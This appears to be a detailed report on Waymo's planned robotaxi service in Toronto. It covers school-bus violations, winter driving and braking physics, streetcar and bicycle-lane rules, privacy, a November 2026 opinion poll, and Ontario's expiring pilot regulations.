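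Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update and had worked with the district to collect data on the buses' light patterns, according to The Independent. The Austin counts are too small to show whether there was an early improvement. If the total stood at 19 around 20 November, the district recorded five more violations in roughly five weeks of school, allowing for holidays. The earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight. The drop could easily be chance, since an unchanged rate would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time.

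The violation of 12 January also involved a mistake by a remote agent, which the November update to the driving software could not have prevented. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. It sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo did. There was no crash. Waymo could reduce such errors with better training, a clearer question or a rule that the car waits whenever it can see a stop arm.

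NHTSA has since found that most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent, because the fleet was growing and the period after the update was much longer than the roughly eight weeks between the first known case and the update. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

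Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Cars can illegally pass a school bus without being ticketed, so the lack of citations doesn't prove that the violations stopped. If they did, Waymo fixed the problem across its fleet about four months after finishing the update that was meant to fix it. NHTSA's new investigation covers 2,895 cars, and the agency has not yet decided whether the 2025 recall was adequate.

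## Snow, streetcars and bicycle lanes: Toronto's driving conditions

Waymo's faults around school buses and in construction zones appeared on American roads that were mostly free of snow. Toronto has months of snow and ice, streetcars that let passengers off into a traffic lane, and bicycle lanes along busy curbs. Waymo has tested in snow for years with people at the wheel, but it did not open a driverless service in a city with heavy snow until September 2026.

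### What snow does to the sensors

A snowflake in front of a lidar reflects part of the laser pulse. The lidar records a point in mid-air, and less light reaches the car or person behind the flake. Software can delete many of these false points because they are scattered and disappear from one scan to the next, while a pedestrian returns a dense cluster of points that moves steadily. But a filter strict enough to remove all the snow may also remove the few points returned by a distant person in a dark coat.

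Eran Ofir, who runs the automated driving software company Imagry, told Smart Cities Dive that cameras lose contrast in falling snow and that the low winter sun can blind them. Radar works best in falling snow because its waves are much longer than light waves and pass through most of it, but a car relying mainly on radar would have less information about what was ahead.

Slush is a bigger threat than falling snow because it can cover all three kinds of sensor at once. Having several kinds is less of a safeguard if a passing truck can cover every sensor on the left side of the car with slush. Frances Zhu, a professor at the Colorado School of Mines, said that snow, ice and slush on the sensor housings can "blind or degrade performance", according to Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*

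Research in Toronto suggests that falling snow interferes less with locating a car than people tend to assume. *Are We Ready for Radar to Replace Lidar in All-Weather Mapping and Localization?* (2022), by Keenan Burnett and colleagues at the University of Toronto, compared lidar and radar on repeated drives along the same route in different seasons. The researchers had expected radar to do better in bad weather, but lidar located the car most accurately even during a snowstorm. The result covers only locating the car, which involves matching a scan to buildings and poles and is easier than detecting a child between two parked cars.

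Snow on the ground changes where people drive. A robotaxi's map shows where the lane lines are under the snow, but other drivers follow the tire tracks. Snowbanks push parked cars away from the curb, and two marked lanes can become one and a half. A robotaxi may therefore have to ignore a painted line even when it can locate the line to within centimetres. Zhu said automated vehicles struggle with partly covered roads and uneven plowing because they have difficulty with subtle cues such as curb edges and snowbanks. Mark Schmelzle, an engineer at the automated shuttle company May Mobility, said in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026) that the edges of a snowbank move, unlike those of a building, which stay the same all year.

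Partly covered signs are also hard to read, according to Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming*. The car's map helps with permanent signs because it can mark a stop sign that the car cannot read. The map does not help with a temporary sign for a closed lane, and Waymo's cars have had trouble with closed lanes even in clear weather.

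### Braking on ice

A car's braking distance is *d* = *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is its speed, *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared and *μ* is the coefficient of friction between the tires and the road. *μ* is typically about 0.7 on dry pavement, 0.2 on packed snow and 0.1 on ice. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, the braking distance on dry pavement is 11.1² ÷ (2 × 0.7 × 9.81), or about 9 metres, and on ice it is seven times as long.

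The table adds the distance the car covers before the brakes act. The delays are 0.3 seconds for the software and one second for a human driver, the same illustrative figures used in the earlier example of a woman stepping out from behind a van.

| Surface | Braking distance from 40 km/h | Total, software | Total, human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry pavement (*μ* = 0.7) | 9 m | 12 m | 20 m |
| Packed snow (*μ* = 0.2) | 31 m | 35 m | 43 m |
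| Ice (*μ* = 0.1) | 63 m | 66 m | 74 m |

If the woman steps out 15 metres ahead, the robotaxi stops in time on dry pavement but hits her on packed snow or ice. To stop in time, it could be going no faster than about 25 km/h on packed snow or 18 km/h on ice.

The software's quicker reaction shortens the stopping distance by about eight metres on every surface, which is almost 40 percent of the human driver's stopping distance on dry pavement but only about 10 percent on ice. Safety in winter therefore depends less on fast reactions and more on choosing a low enough speed beforehand. A robotaxi could be good at this, since it has no driver who might be in a hurry. Winter tires would also help. Ontario does not require them on ordinary cars, but the Registrar could make them a condition of Waymo's approval.

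In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025), Waymo says its software can tell snow, slush, ice and normal pavement apart, and that the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. Each car also shares the road conditions it detects with the rest of the local fleet. Black ice is the hardest condition to detect. Zhu described it as nearly invisible even to advanced sensors, so the first car to reach a patch may detect it only when its tires slip, but sharing that information protects the cars behind it.

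A self-driving car also has to respond safely to the hazards it recognizes. The car that came to a flooded road in April 2026 detected the water and slowed down, but kept going.

### Waymo's winter equipment and tests

Waymo began cold-weather testing in 2012, when it was still a Google project, and took its cars to Michigan for the winter of 2017, according to Waymo (2017). It has since driven in snow in Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and California's Sierra Nevada. It has also tested in Detroit, and it started driving in Minneapolis in November 2025.

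Waymo designed much of its sixth-generation driving system in response to those trips. The system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with preventive measures on each sensor to keep its view clear and cleaning equipment that can vary with the climate (Waymo, 2024). According to the October 2025 post, heating elements also help keep the sensors clear, so the car does not have to pull over. In February, Waymo described lidar that penetrates bad weather better and new radar software for rain and snow (Waymo, 2026). These changes address the problems that Zhu and others raised, but Waymo has not published results showing how well they work, such as how far away the system detects a pedestrian in heavy snow or how often slush blocks a sensor.

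By October 2025 Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, which implies fewer than 100,000 (160,000 kilometres). Waymo's own crash analysis uses a human benchmark of about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have fewer than 0.4 injury crashes over the distance Waymo had driven in snow. Snow would raise the number, but even a perfect record over so few miles could not show that the system is safer than people in winter. Waymo also tests skids on closed courses, uses a snow chamber, and runs simulations. These help find faults, but a simulated skid will be unrealistic if the assumed tire grip is wrong.

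Waymo gained less experience than it expected from the winter of 2025–26 in Denver. About a dozen of its cars drove there with employees at the wheel, but the city had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century, Westword reported. Sandy Karp, a Waymo spokesperson, replied that the entire fleet benefits from whatever one car learns, including during snowstorms in Minneapolis. That answer is good for skills such as recognizing slush but weaker for local habits, such as which streets a city plows first and where it piles the snow. Waymo itself said in PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026) that it was learning "how each city responds to snow".

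On 3 March 2026 Waymo released videos of its cars in winter conditions in six cities, including Detroit, New York and Denver. The footage shows that the cars can drive in snow, but not how often they fail, because Waymo chose the clips. The Philadelphia clip showed a freshly plowed street, and the cars there had a safety driver. Testing in Minneapolis was also supervised, according to The Minnesota Daily's *Waymo begins testing in Minneapolis for its new expansion*.

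Waymo's first winter of driving in Toronto will have similar limits because the Jaguars there are an older generation of car than the Ojai, which carries the sixth-generation system. The Jaguars can record where snowbanks form and how people drive around them, but they will provide little evidence about the newer system's sensors and cleaning equipment.

### Driverless rides in snow

Denver is the closest thing to a trial run for Toronto. Chuang (2026) reported in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* that employees had been riding in driverless Ojais for more than a month before the launch, and that the cars often drove empty. Waymo opened the service to selected members of the public on 1 September 2026, with dozens of cars covering 60 square miles (155 square kilometres), Prentzel reported in The Colorado Sun.

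Denver averages about 56 inches (142 centimetres) of snow a year, compared with less than five inches in Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. The long-term average at Denver's airport is 47 inches (119 centimetres). Toronto gets a similar amount, a little over a metre, but Denver's snow often melts quickly in the sun.

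TNW noted that Waymo did not say at the launch whether the Denver cars would drive in snow. The company's announcement, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, does not mention snow either. The Denver service opened in late summer, so its launch is not evidence that it works in snow. It is unclear whether the cars have since carried passengers through a snowstorm or been kept off the road during one.

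An ice storm in Atlanta might have provided an earlier test. On 23 January 2026, the day before an ice storm warning took effect, Waymo had not changed its service and said it would adjust operations as needed, according to AJC's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026). Forecasters expected up to an inch of ice, and officials had asked all drivers to stay off the roads from the evening of 24 January.

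Ethan Teicher, a Waymo spokesperson, told Smart Cities Dive that in the immediate future the company would treat snowfall as a cautious driver would and pause when necessary. Waymo has suspended service for other kinds of weather. On 23 November 2026 it paused rides across the San Francisco Bay Area because of forecasts of severe storms and unusually high tides (Lund, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving*).

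May Mobility has also been cautious in winter. Its vans in Eden Prairie, near Minneapolis, drove themselves about 60 percent of the time, but people did all the driving during a snowstorm on 9 December 2025. People also drive on days below 0°F (−18°C), because the vans' sensors are not rated for such cold. Waymo uses different sensors, so these limits may not apply to its vehicles in Toronto.

Pausing service is the safe choice when a storm is forecast, but it is harder when snow arrives early and the cars are already carrying passengers. Waymo's cars are designed to stop safely when conditions worsen, which the company has compared to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass, according to TNW. On a Toronto side street with snowbanks on both sides, there may be nowhere to pull over, and a storm would affect the whole fleet at once. Dozens of cars looking for a place to stop could block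 plows and ambulances, much as the San Francisco power cut left stalled cars in the streets.

Frequent pauses would also complicate any later comparison with human drivers. If Toronto's robotaxis stayed parked on the 20 worst days of the winter while people kept driving and crashing, the robotaxis' average crash rate would look better even if they drove no better than people on the other days. A fair comparison would leave those days out for both groups. It would also have to count the pauses, because a service that stops whenever it snows cannot replace many of the winter trips people now make by car.

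Under European Union rules, a regulator must approve a self-driving car's weather limits as part of its operational design domain, and the car must bring itself to a safe condition when it reaches them. Ontario has no fixed standard for snow, but the Registrar could set one for Waymo, similar to the snow limits that Magna planned for its delivery robots.

### Streetcar doors

On most of Toronto's downtown streetcar routes, including those on Queen, Dundas and College streets, streetcars run down the middle of the road and share lanes with cars. At many stops, passengers wait on the sidewalk and cross a traffic lane to board when the streetcar arrives. Passengers getting off cross the same lane to reach the sidewalk.

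Section 166 of Ontario's Highway Traffic Act protects people getting on and off streetcars. A driver who comes up behind a streetcar stopped for passengers must stay at least two metres back from the nearest door in use, and must not pass until the passengers have boarded or safely reached the side of the street. The rule does not apply where the city has set aside a safety zone, such as a raised island beside the track. Drivers also may not overtake a streetcar on its left, except on one-way streets.

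To obey the rule, a robotaxi must detect pedestrians and also recognize that the long vehicle in the next lane is a streetcar, that it is stopping for passengers rather than a red light, and that the stop has no island. A Toronto streetcar is about 30 metres long with several doors on its right side, so if the doors open when a robotaxi is halfway along it, passengers will step out both ahead of and behind the car. The safest solution is to drop back whenever a streetcar approaches a stop, before its doors open. This matters even more on packed snow, where a car at 40 km/h needs about 35 metres to stop.

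In *Taxis and ride-sharing in Toronto*, a discussion on the UrbanToronto forum, one member asked how a car that fails to stop for a flashing school bus would deal with a streetcar that was letting people off. The question is fair, although an anonymous post is not evidence. Waymo's cars drove past school buses despite their flashing red lights and stop-sign arms, and streetcars have no such arm. However, streetcar stops are fixed, so Waymo can mark them on its map in advance, which it could not do for every place a school bus might stop.

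Waymo has gained some relevant experience from its years in San Francisco. Streetcars and light rail trains there also share lanes with cars on parts of the network, and at some stops passengers cross a lane to board from the road. Waymo's cars have learned to share the street with these passengers and with long vehicles that cannot swerve. They have also had far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians there than Waymo expected of human drivers, though the published counts do not separate streetcar passengers from other pedestrians.

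But California's rule is less strict than Ontario's. Drivers there must also stop behind the doors, but at an intersection with a traffic signal they may pass a stopped streetcar at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) if they take care. In Toronto this would be illegal at any stop without a safety zone, and many stops are at traffic lights. Waymo therefore cannot rely on its San Francisco driving behaviour in Toronto. A good record in San Francisco would not show that the cars obey Ontario's rule. Nor would a low injury count, since a car can pass open doors many times without injuring anyone.

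Supervised testing can measure how Waymo's cars handle stopped streetcars. Waymo could report how many stopped streetcars its cars met, how many times the software waited in the right place, and how often the safety driver had to brake. Streetcars are so common downtown that a small fleet could collect thousands of examples in a few months. Collecting enough data to show anything about serious injuries would take far longer.

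Stalled robotaxis could also hold up streetcars. A bus can often steer around a car that has stopped to wait for remote assistance, but a streetcar has to wait behind it, along with every streetcar that follows. Snow makes this more likely, because cars that cannot reach the curb stop closer to the rails. Waymo told PhillyVoice that its cars can navigate around snowbanks, but that it was still working on where to pick up and drop off riders beside them. For now, a passenger who arrives at a snowbank can press a button in the app to make the car pull ahead. On Queen Street, the car could then block the streetcar again when it stops.

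### Stopping in bicycle lanes

The evidence that Waymo's cars stop in bicycle lanes comes mainly from San Francisco. In an article quoted on the UrbanToronto forum, Christopher White, executive director of the San Francisco bicycle coalition, said that the cars pull into the lanes "all the time" for pickups and drop-offs. He called the practice "neither legal nor safe", and said Waymo told advocates that expecting its cars to respect bicycle lanes was "too high a bar", because customers expect to get out there.

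This is an opponent's account of what Waymo said, and it does not show how often the cars stop in bicycle lanes or whether they do so more than taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who also stop there. If White's account is accurate, the cars stop there because Waymo chose to allow it, not because they fail to detect the lane, and the company could change this throughout a city with a software update.

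One argument for stopping in a bicycle lane is that the passenger can step straight onto the sidewalk, while a passenger who gets out in the traffic lane has to cross the path of the bicycles. The car could avoid stopping in either lane by driving on to a side street or a loading zone. The passenger would then have a short walk, which is a minor inconvenience for most people but a serious one for some people with disabilities. Waymo could make an exception for those passengers and otherwise keep its cars out of the bicycle lanes.

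A car in a bicycle lane forces cyclists into the traffic lane. On a street with streetcars, they may also have to cross the rails, which can trap a bicycle wheel and are slippery when wet. Waymo's lower rate of injury crashes with cyclists does not rule out these dangers, because its figures leave out crashes in which nothing touched its car.

The other danger is an opening door. According to the same article, a San Francisco cyclist is suing Waymo over a collision with a door that a passenger opened after the car pulled into a bicycle lane to drop them off. One lawsuit is little evidence of how common such crashes are, but it shows how a passenger can cause a collision that the driving software cannot prevent once the car has stopped.

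A cyclist riding at 20 km/h who takes a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about nine metres to stop. If a passenger opens a car door closer than that, braking will not prevent a collision, so the passenger needs a warning before pulling the handle. Waymo's Safe Exit feature alerts passengers to approaching cyclists, and its newest system has short-range lidars that the company says help when doors open near pedestrians or cyclists. These sensors monitor the lane more reliably than a passenger looking back from the rear seat. But a passenger can ignore an alert, and a robotaxi has no driver to tell them to wait.

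Ontario law requires anyone who opens a car door, including a passenger, to check first that it will not endanger others, but the car's software determines where a Waymo stops to let passengers out. Before driverless testing begins, the Registrar could bar Waymo's cars from stopping in bicycle lanes for ordinary pickups and drop-offs, and require the company to report each time one does.

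## Residents' concerns and the opinion poll, November 2026

By 3 November 2026, people in Toronto had started seeing Waymo's cars and were "already raising safety concerns", according to a story that MobileSyrup and blogTO carried. Less than two weeks later, Liaison Strategies polled 1,000 residents. Most supported Waymo's tests as long as a person sat at the wheel, and about half opposed paid rides with no one at the wheel.

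### The cars on the road now and the driverless cars to come

The cars people saw had human drivers, so most of the usual fears about robotaxis did not apply yet. Those fears begin to apply in supervised testing, which Waymo planned to start that autumn, because the software can then make mistakes that the safety driver has to catch.

Coverage of the cars up to early December includes no report of a crash or other incident in Toronto, as expected after so little driving. Waymo has not said how many cars it had in the city, but ten cars each driving 150 kilometres a day for six weeks would cover 63,000 kilometres. At the rate for human drivers in Waymo's American comparison, there would be about 0.15 injury crashes over that distance, and an 86 percent chance of none. Minor scrapes are more common, but Waymo has to report them only to the province, which does not have to publish them.

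Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had clearer information about who was driving when Waymo sent cars to the Boston area for about six weeks in 2025. The City of Cambridge (2025) told them that trained drivers would be at the wheel at all times and that the cars would not operate in autonomous mode, and it showed them a picture of the car. A similar notice would help in Toronto, but the city would have to update it, because Waymo went to Cambridge only to collect data and plans to do much more in Toronto.

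Torontonians may also see driverless cars sooner than they expect. Nichols, in the technology publication BetaKit, described a pilot with human drivers until 2028. But Waymo normally tests without drivers before it admits its first riders, so a 2028 launch could mean driverless cars on the streets in 2027.

Many of the concerns about those later cars predate the first Waymo sightings in the city. *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto under pilot program for self-driving vehicles* (Reynolds, 2026) reported that sceptics say automated vehicles struggle in heavy traffic and bad weather. In the same story, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company was committed to safer streets and more accessible mobility, a statement of aims that does not address how the cars handle snow. On its Toronto page, Waymo argues that its system never gets distracted or tired, and says it supports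 Vision Zero, the goal of eliminating road deaths.

A writer in the Toronto magazine Spacing doubted that American results would carry over to narrow streets with many pedestrians and bicycle lanes, and argued that Waymo should have to prove these differences do not matter. Waymo's crash comparison partly addresses this concern, because it excludes freeways and adjusts for the busy districts where the cars drive. But Waymo should still bear the burden of proof, because it has data that residents lack on how its cars behave on different kinds of street.

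Other objections were unrelated to crashes. *Tell Doug Ford* (Khasir, 2026), a petition page for the group Technologists for Democracy, argued that robotaxis would take riders from public transit and add to congestion by driving around empty. It also warned that local drivers would lose work to software engineers in California and low-paid support staff abroad.

There is good evidence for the congestion argument, since Waymo's cars in California drive almost half their miles without a rider. But taxis and Uber cars also drive empty between fares, so the effect on Toronto's traffic depends on which trips the robotaxis replace. The transit argument is weaker because a subway ride costs a small fraction of a taxi fare, and robotaxis would probably compete first with taxis and ride-hailing. They could still draw some passengers from transit, especially people with money to spare, as the petition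 says.

McGrath thinks the best good-faith argument against Waymo is that there is "no problem facing Toronto for which the answer is 'more cars'". A clean safety record would not address that argument or Mayor Olivia Chow's concern about jobs. Voters re-elected Chow, the city's most prominent sceptic, on 26 October, so she will still be in office as the testing proceeds.

### What the cars record as they map the city

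Privacy is the only concern that applies equally to cars with and without a human driver. The sensors record the street in both cases, and recording is the sole purpose of the manual trips.

Lidar records a pedestrian as a cluster of points with a recognizable outline but no readable face. The cameras are more intrusive, because a person standing on the sidewalk often appears in their images. The cars also carry outside microphones to detect sirens. Waymo (2026) says in the privacy policy for its services, last updated on 25 August, that it has safeguards designed to limit how much human speech the microphones collect.

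The recordings include people who happened to be there. Mapping the streets does not require footage of them, but footage of real pedestrians helps engineers improve and test the software's predictions, so removing everyone would make the recordings less useful.

Waymo is most direct about this in the part of its policy for Europe and the United Kingdom, where it says that it collects camera and microphone data to map local roads and to test and improve its vehicles. It adds that the data about members of the public may include faces and licence plates. The part for Canada has no such statement, but the cars do the same job with the same kinds of sensors in both places, so they very probably record faces in Toronto too. Magna's *Privacy Notice* does state that the company's delivery vehicles may collect images of people's faces. The sign-up form on Waymo's Toronto page links to a separate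 privacy notice for Ontario, which may be more specific than the general policy.

The Canadian part of the general policy lets people without a Waymo account, including passers-by, fill in a form to see, correct or delete personal information about themselves. Waymo may charge a small fee for access.

Using these rights could be difficult. In Britain, people who ask for footage from the outside cameras get a blurred clip of about 30 seconds from a particular time and place, and Waymo stresses that requests must be precise. If Waymo handles Canadian requests in a similar way, a Torontonian who wants to see or erase a recording would need to note the street and time when the car passed, and someone who did not notice the car would have little chance of finding the footage.

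Waymo says in its help page *Cameras inside the car* that its systems "are not designed" to use outside camera data to identify individuals. This means the cars are not running face recognition on the people they pass, but someone else could still recognize a face in the footage later. Waymo's policy allows it to disclose personal information in response to government requests, including those from the police. Waymo also warns Canadians that their information may leave the country and become accessible to foreign authorities.

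The petition raised the concern that American law enforcement could obtain data about Canadians, and Waymo's own policy confirms that this is possible. How often it would happen is unknown. A city could reduce the risk by asking Waymo to blur faces before storing the footage, to delete recordings after a fixed period, or to keep them in Canada. Blurring could make the software worse at judging whether a pedestrian has noticed the car, which was Magna's reason for leaving faces visible. A deletion deadline would have a smaller drawback. In its general policy, Waymo sets no number of days and says only that it will not keep personal information longer than "reasonably necessary".

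Some people worry that Google will also get the footage. Waymo says it operates independently from Google and will not share personal information with Google for Google's own purposes, except with consent or in the cases its policy lists.

### The Liaison Strategies poll

Liaison conducted its poll on 14 and 15 November and published it on 17 November. Wilson reported that the firm dialled random landline and mobile numbers and used a recorded voice to survey 1,000 Toronto residents. It weighted the answers by age, gender and region to match the 2021 census.

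In the poll, 64 percent supported letting Waymo test its cars on city streets with a human driver. Only 36 percent supported paid rides with no driver, and 51 percent opposed them. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 30 percent of respondents strongly against them and 13 percent strongly in favour.

The margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. It comes from the formula 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people polled. With *p* at 0.5, where the margin is widest, and *n* at 1,000, the result is 0.031. The true share opposed to paid driverless rides could therefore be from about 48 to 54 percent. *Most Torontonians back Waymo testing, new poll shows* (Casaletto, 2026) described a majority as opposed, which may be right but is not certain. It is much more certain that opponents outnumber supporters, because they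 lead by 15 points and the margin of error on that lead is about six points.

These margins of error cover only chance variation from random sampling. Many people hang up on automated calls, and those who stay on the line may have stronger opinions or more free time. Weighting corrects for age, gender and region but not for these differences.

In the poll, 45 percent of respondents expected driverless cars to make the streets more dangerous for people walking or cycling, and 19 percent expected them to make the streets safer. Respondents most often named snow and ice as their top concern (24 percent), followed by the safety of pedestrians and cyclists (22 percent). The difference is well within the margin of error, so neither concern clearly ranks first. Waymo has much less evidence of how its cars perform without a driver in snow than around pedestrians.

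Views about safety do not fully explain views about paid driverless rides. Since 36 percent support the rides and only 19 percent expect safer streets, at least 17 percent of respondents support the rides without expecting them to make walking or cycling safer. They may want cheaper trips or be curious. At least 6 percent oppose the rides without expecting more danger. More safety data from Waymo would be unlikely to change the minds of people who oppose the rides because of lost jobs or extra traffic.

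Among people aged 18 to 34, 47 percent supported paid driverless rides, compared with 22 percent of those 65 and older. The margins of error for these groups are wider than for the full poll. If each group had about 200 people, the 25-point gap would have a margin of about nine points, so the difference between the generations is real. David Valentin, a principal at Liaison, pointed out that support falls short of a majority even among the youngest adults, but their 47 percent would have a margin of about seven points, so a slim majority would still be possible.

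California's order barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways became public on the day Liaison published its poll results, so respondents had not heard about it. The same poll a week later might have found more opposition.

### What $5 off is worth

Liaison also asked people to choose between a Waymo and another ride that would arrive at the same time. In one version both cost $20, and in the other the Waymo was $5 cheaper.

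| Fares | Human driver | Waymo | No choice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both $20 | 71% | 15% | 14% |
| Human driver $20, Waymo $15 | 59% | 27% | 14% |

The $5 discount moved 12 percent of respondents from the human driver to Waymo, assuming that nobody moved the other way. Those people prefer a human driver, but not enough to pay $5 more for one. The 59 percent who stayed with the human driver say they would pay at least $5 more, which is a strong preference because $5 is a quarter of the full fare.

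If every extra dollar off had the same effect as each of the first five, the two rides would be equally popular at a discount of nearly $12, with the Waymo costing a little over $8. Each dollar would shift 2.4 points from the other ride to the Waymo, shrinking the 56-point gap at equal fares by 4.8 points. This is only a rough guide, because two prices are too few to show that the effect is steady, and some people might refuse a driverless car at any price.

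Waymo has charged more than Uber and Lyft in the United States, although the gap was shrinking quickly when The Peak's *Waymo plots its Canadian expansion* reported on the company's plan to apply in Ontario. If a Waymo ride cost more than one with a human driver, presumably fewer people would choose it than the 15 percent who did at the same fare.

Waymo could still have enough customers for a business if only 15 percent of Toronto's roughly 2.3 million adults used it. That is about 345,000 people, and if each took one ride every six months, Waymo would have about 1,900 rides a day. FutureSearch estimates that Waymo's American fleet provides around 20 paid rides per car per day, so these occasional riders alone would keep nearly 100 cars busy. Because the service could succeed commercially without being popular with most residents, full cars would not show that most had come to approve of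 it.

People answering a phone poll also don't have to pay for the ride they choose. Someone who says they would pay $5 more for a human driver may not do so at midnight in the rain, particularly if the driverless car is closer. The question held arrival times equal, which made the effect of price easy to measure but removed one of the main reasons people choose one ride over another.

### What residents want to happen next

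Liaison gave respondents four options for the next step. Eighteen percent wanted to end testing, and 35 percent wanted testing to continue with a driver and no public driverless rides. Thirty percent supported a trial of driverless rides in selected areas, and 11 percent wanted to go straight to an ongoing paid service. The remaining 6 percent chose none of these.

In total, 53 percent want supervised testing at most, and 41 percent want at least some driverless rides. The 12-point difference has a margin of error of about six points, so the first group is very probably larger. But the 53 percent includes both people who want Waymo gone and people who are content with what it is doing now. It is equally accurate to say that 76 percent want testing to continue in some form.

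The most popular answer, testing with a driver, is close to Waymo's plan for the next year or so. People who chose it may want a driver in the car permanently, or may only think November 2026 was too early to remove one. The poll did not separate these views, though the two groups would react very differently in 2028.

Supporters of some driverless rides would outnumber the cautious side if just over 6 percent of residents switched from supporting testing with a driver to supporting driverless rides in selected areas. A year of testing without incident could bring about that change, but one serious crash could move at least as many people the other way.

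Offering a limited trial seems to raise support slightly. The share of respondents who accepted some form of driverless rides in this question was five percentage points higher than the share who supported paid driverless rides in principle, though the wording of the two questions could explain the difference. A trial in selected areas lets hesitant residents see how the cars behave without committing the whole city, and Waymo usually begins this way.

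### What a poll can predict before the first ride

Few of Liaison's respondents can have used a robotaxi, since none carries passengers in Toronto. Their answers are a good guide to the politics of the coming year, when councillors and provincial ministers will be dealing with voters who have not ridden in one either, but a poorer guide to what those voters will think in 2029.

Public opinion of Waymo could improve as people gain experience with the cars. The Peak reported that Waymo's weekly ridership had doubled in a year to 500,000, so many people do ride once the cars are available. But part of that growth came from new cities and larger fleets, and ridership doesn't measure the views of neighbours who are unwilling to ride.

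Surveys of riders have the same weakness, because riders may have liked the idea before they first used the service. If 15 percent of Torontonians used it, and 90 percent of those riders supported it but only 26 percent of everyone else did, a survey of riders would find 90 percent support. Support across the whole city would be 0.15 × 90 + 0.85 × 26, or about 36 percent, the same as in November 2026.

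Most residents will experience robotaxis from the outside, as pedestrians, cyclists or passengers on a streetcar waiting behind one. The Austin school district became more worried as it grew familiar with Waymo's cars, because they kept passing its stopped buses. Opinion in Toronto may depend more on whether the cars block bicycle lanes than on how pleasant the rides are.

Pollsters could measure changes in opinion better by putting Liaison's questions, in the same words, to new random samples when driverless testing begins and again after the service opens. They should also ask whether each person has ridden in a robotaxi, and run the same poll in a Canadian city without them. If support rose equally in both cities, national news or a general change in attitudes would be a likelier cause than anything Waymo did in Toronto. With 1,000 people in each poll, support for paid driverless rides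 would have to move by more than about four points from its present 36 percent before pollsters could be confident that it had changed.

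## The decisions needed before paid driverless rides, 2027 and 2028

Ontario has no law that clearly allows paid driverless rides. Its testing rules will also expire before Waymo plans to carry its first passengers, because the Government of Ontario's *Ontario Regulation 268/25* (2025) revokes the pilot regulation on 13 October 2027. In the November poll that Wilson reported, Torontonians opposed paid driverless rides by 51 percent to 36.

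### What could replace the pilot program

If the province does nothing, Waymo's permission to test will end on that date, and so will Ontario's ban on automated vehicles, because the same regulation contains both. Waymo's driverless cars would probably still be illegal without an exemption from the province's stunt-driving rules, which prohibit driving with nobody in the driver's seat. It had to exempt driverless trucks from those rules when it wrote its regulation for automated trucks. Cars with a person at the wheel might be able to keep operating, but the pilot's special rules on insurance and collision reports would no longer apply.

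The easiest way to avoid this is another extension, if the Highway Traffic Act lets a pilot run that long. The last extension changed only one date, and it took effect the day the province made it, 27 November 2025, five weeks before the program's tenth anniversary. Earlier participants carried passengers during their trials, so a second extension would let Waymo keep testing in 2028, perhaps with invited passengers who ride free, but it would not settle whether a test can include fares.

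An amendment could settle whether Waymo may charge for rides during testing. Under Ontario's conditions, automated trucks "may engage in commercial activities during testing", and a similar sentence might be enough for Waymo. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation can change these conditions without a new regulation. It could therefore allow paid rides quickly and with little public debate, under a scheme meant for experiments.

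A permanent law would take longer but could cover issues that the pilot leaves open, such as how safe the cars have to be, who gets the ticket when a driverless car runs a red light, and what companies have to publish. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024 and planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Ontario would have to move much faster to finish before October 2027, so an extension while officials write permanent rules seems most likely.

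The province does not appear to have said which option it prefers. Forster called the program's future "uncertain" a week before Waymo's announcement. According to blogTO, Premier Doug Ford is reportedly aware of how it would look to let an American technology company replace local drivers.

Delaying driverless rides could also lead to more injuries. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated vehicles, told Forster, "I'm concerned about automated driving", but added, "I'm terrified about human driving." By a rough estimate from Waymo's published crash rates, a fleet of 100 cars with Waymo's average mileage would prevent about 9 injury crashes a year if its riders would otherwise have driven themselves, and about 18 if they would have taken ride-hailing cars. This assumes that Toronto's drivers crash as often as the American benchmark and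 that Waymo drives as well in Toronto as it does in the United States.

### Ontario's truck pilot and British Columbia's ban

Ontario gave automated trucks a longer pilot with stricter rules. *Ontario Regulation 161/25* (2025) runs until 1 August 2035. It requires $10 million in insurance, twice what Waymo needs for its cars, and gives companies 24 hours after the day of a collision to report it, instead of 10 days.

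The largest difference is in the rules for removing the driver. Under the Government of Ontario's conditions for the truck program, a company begins on roads the ministry considers low-risk. Early testing may exclude transit routes, school zones, streets with many pedestrians and cyclists, bad weather and darkness. Before testing without a driver, the company must complete at least 100,000 kilometres of supervised testing in North America and two years of supervised testing in Ontario, and show that its trucks can handle the same conditions with a driver aboard.

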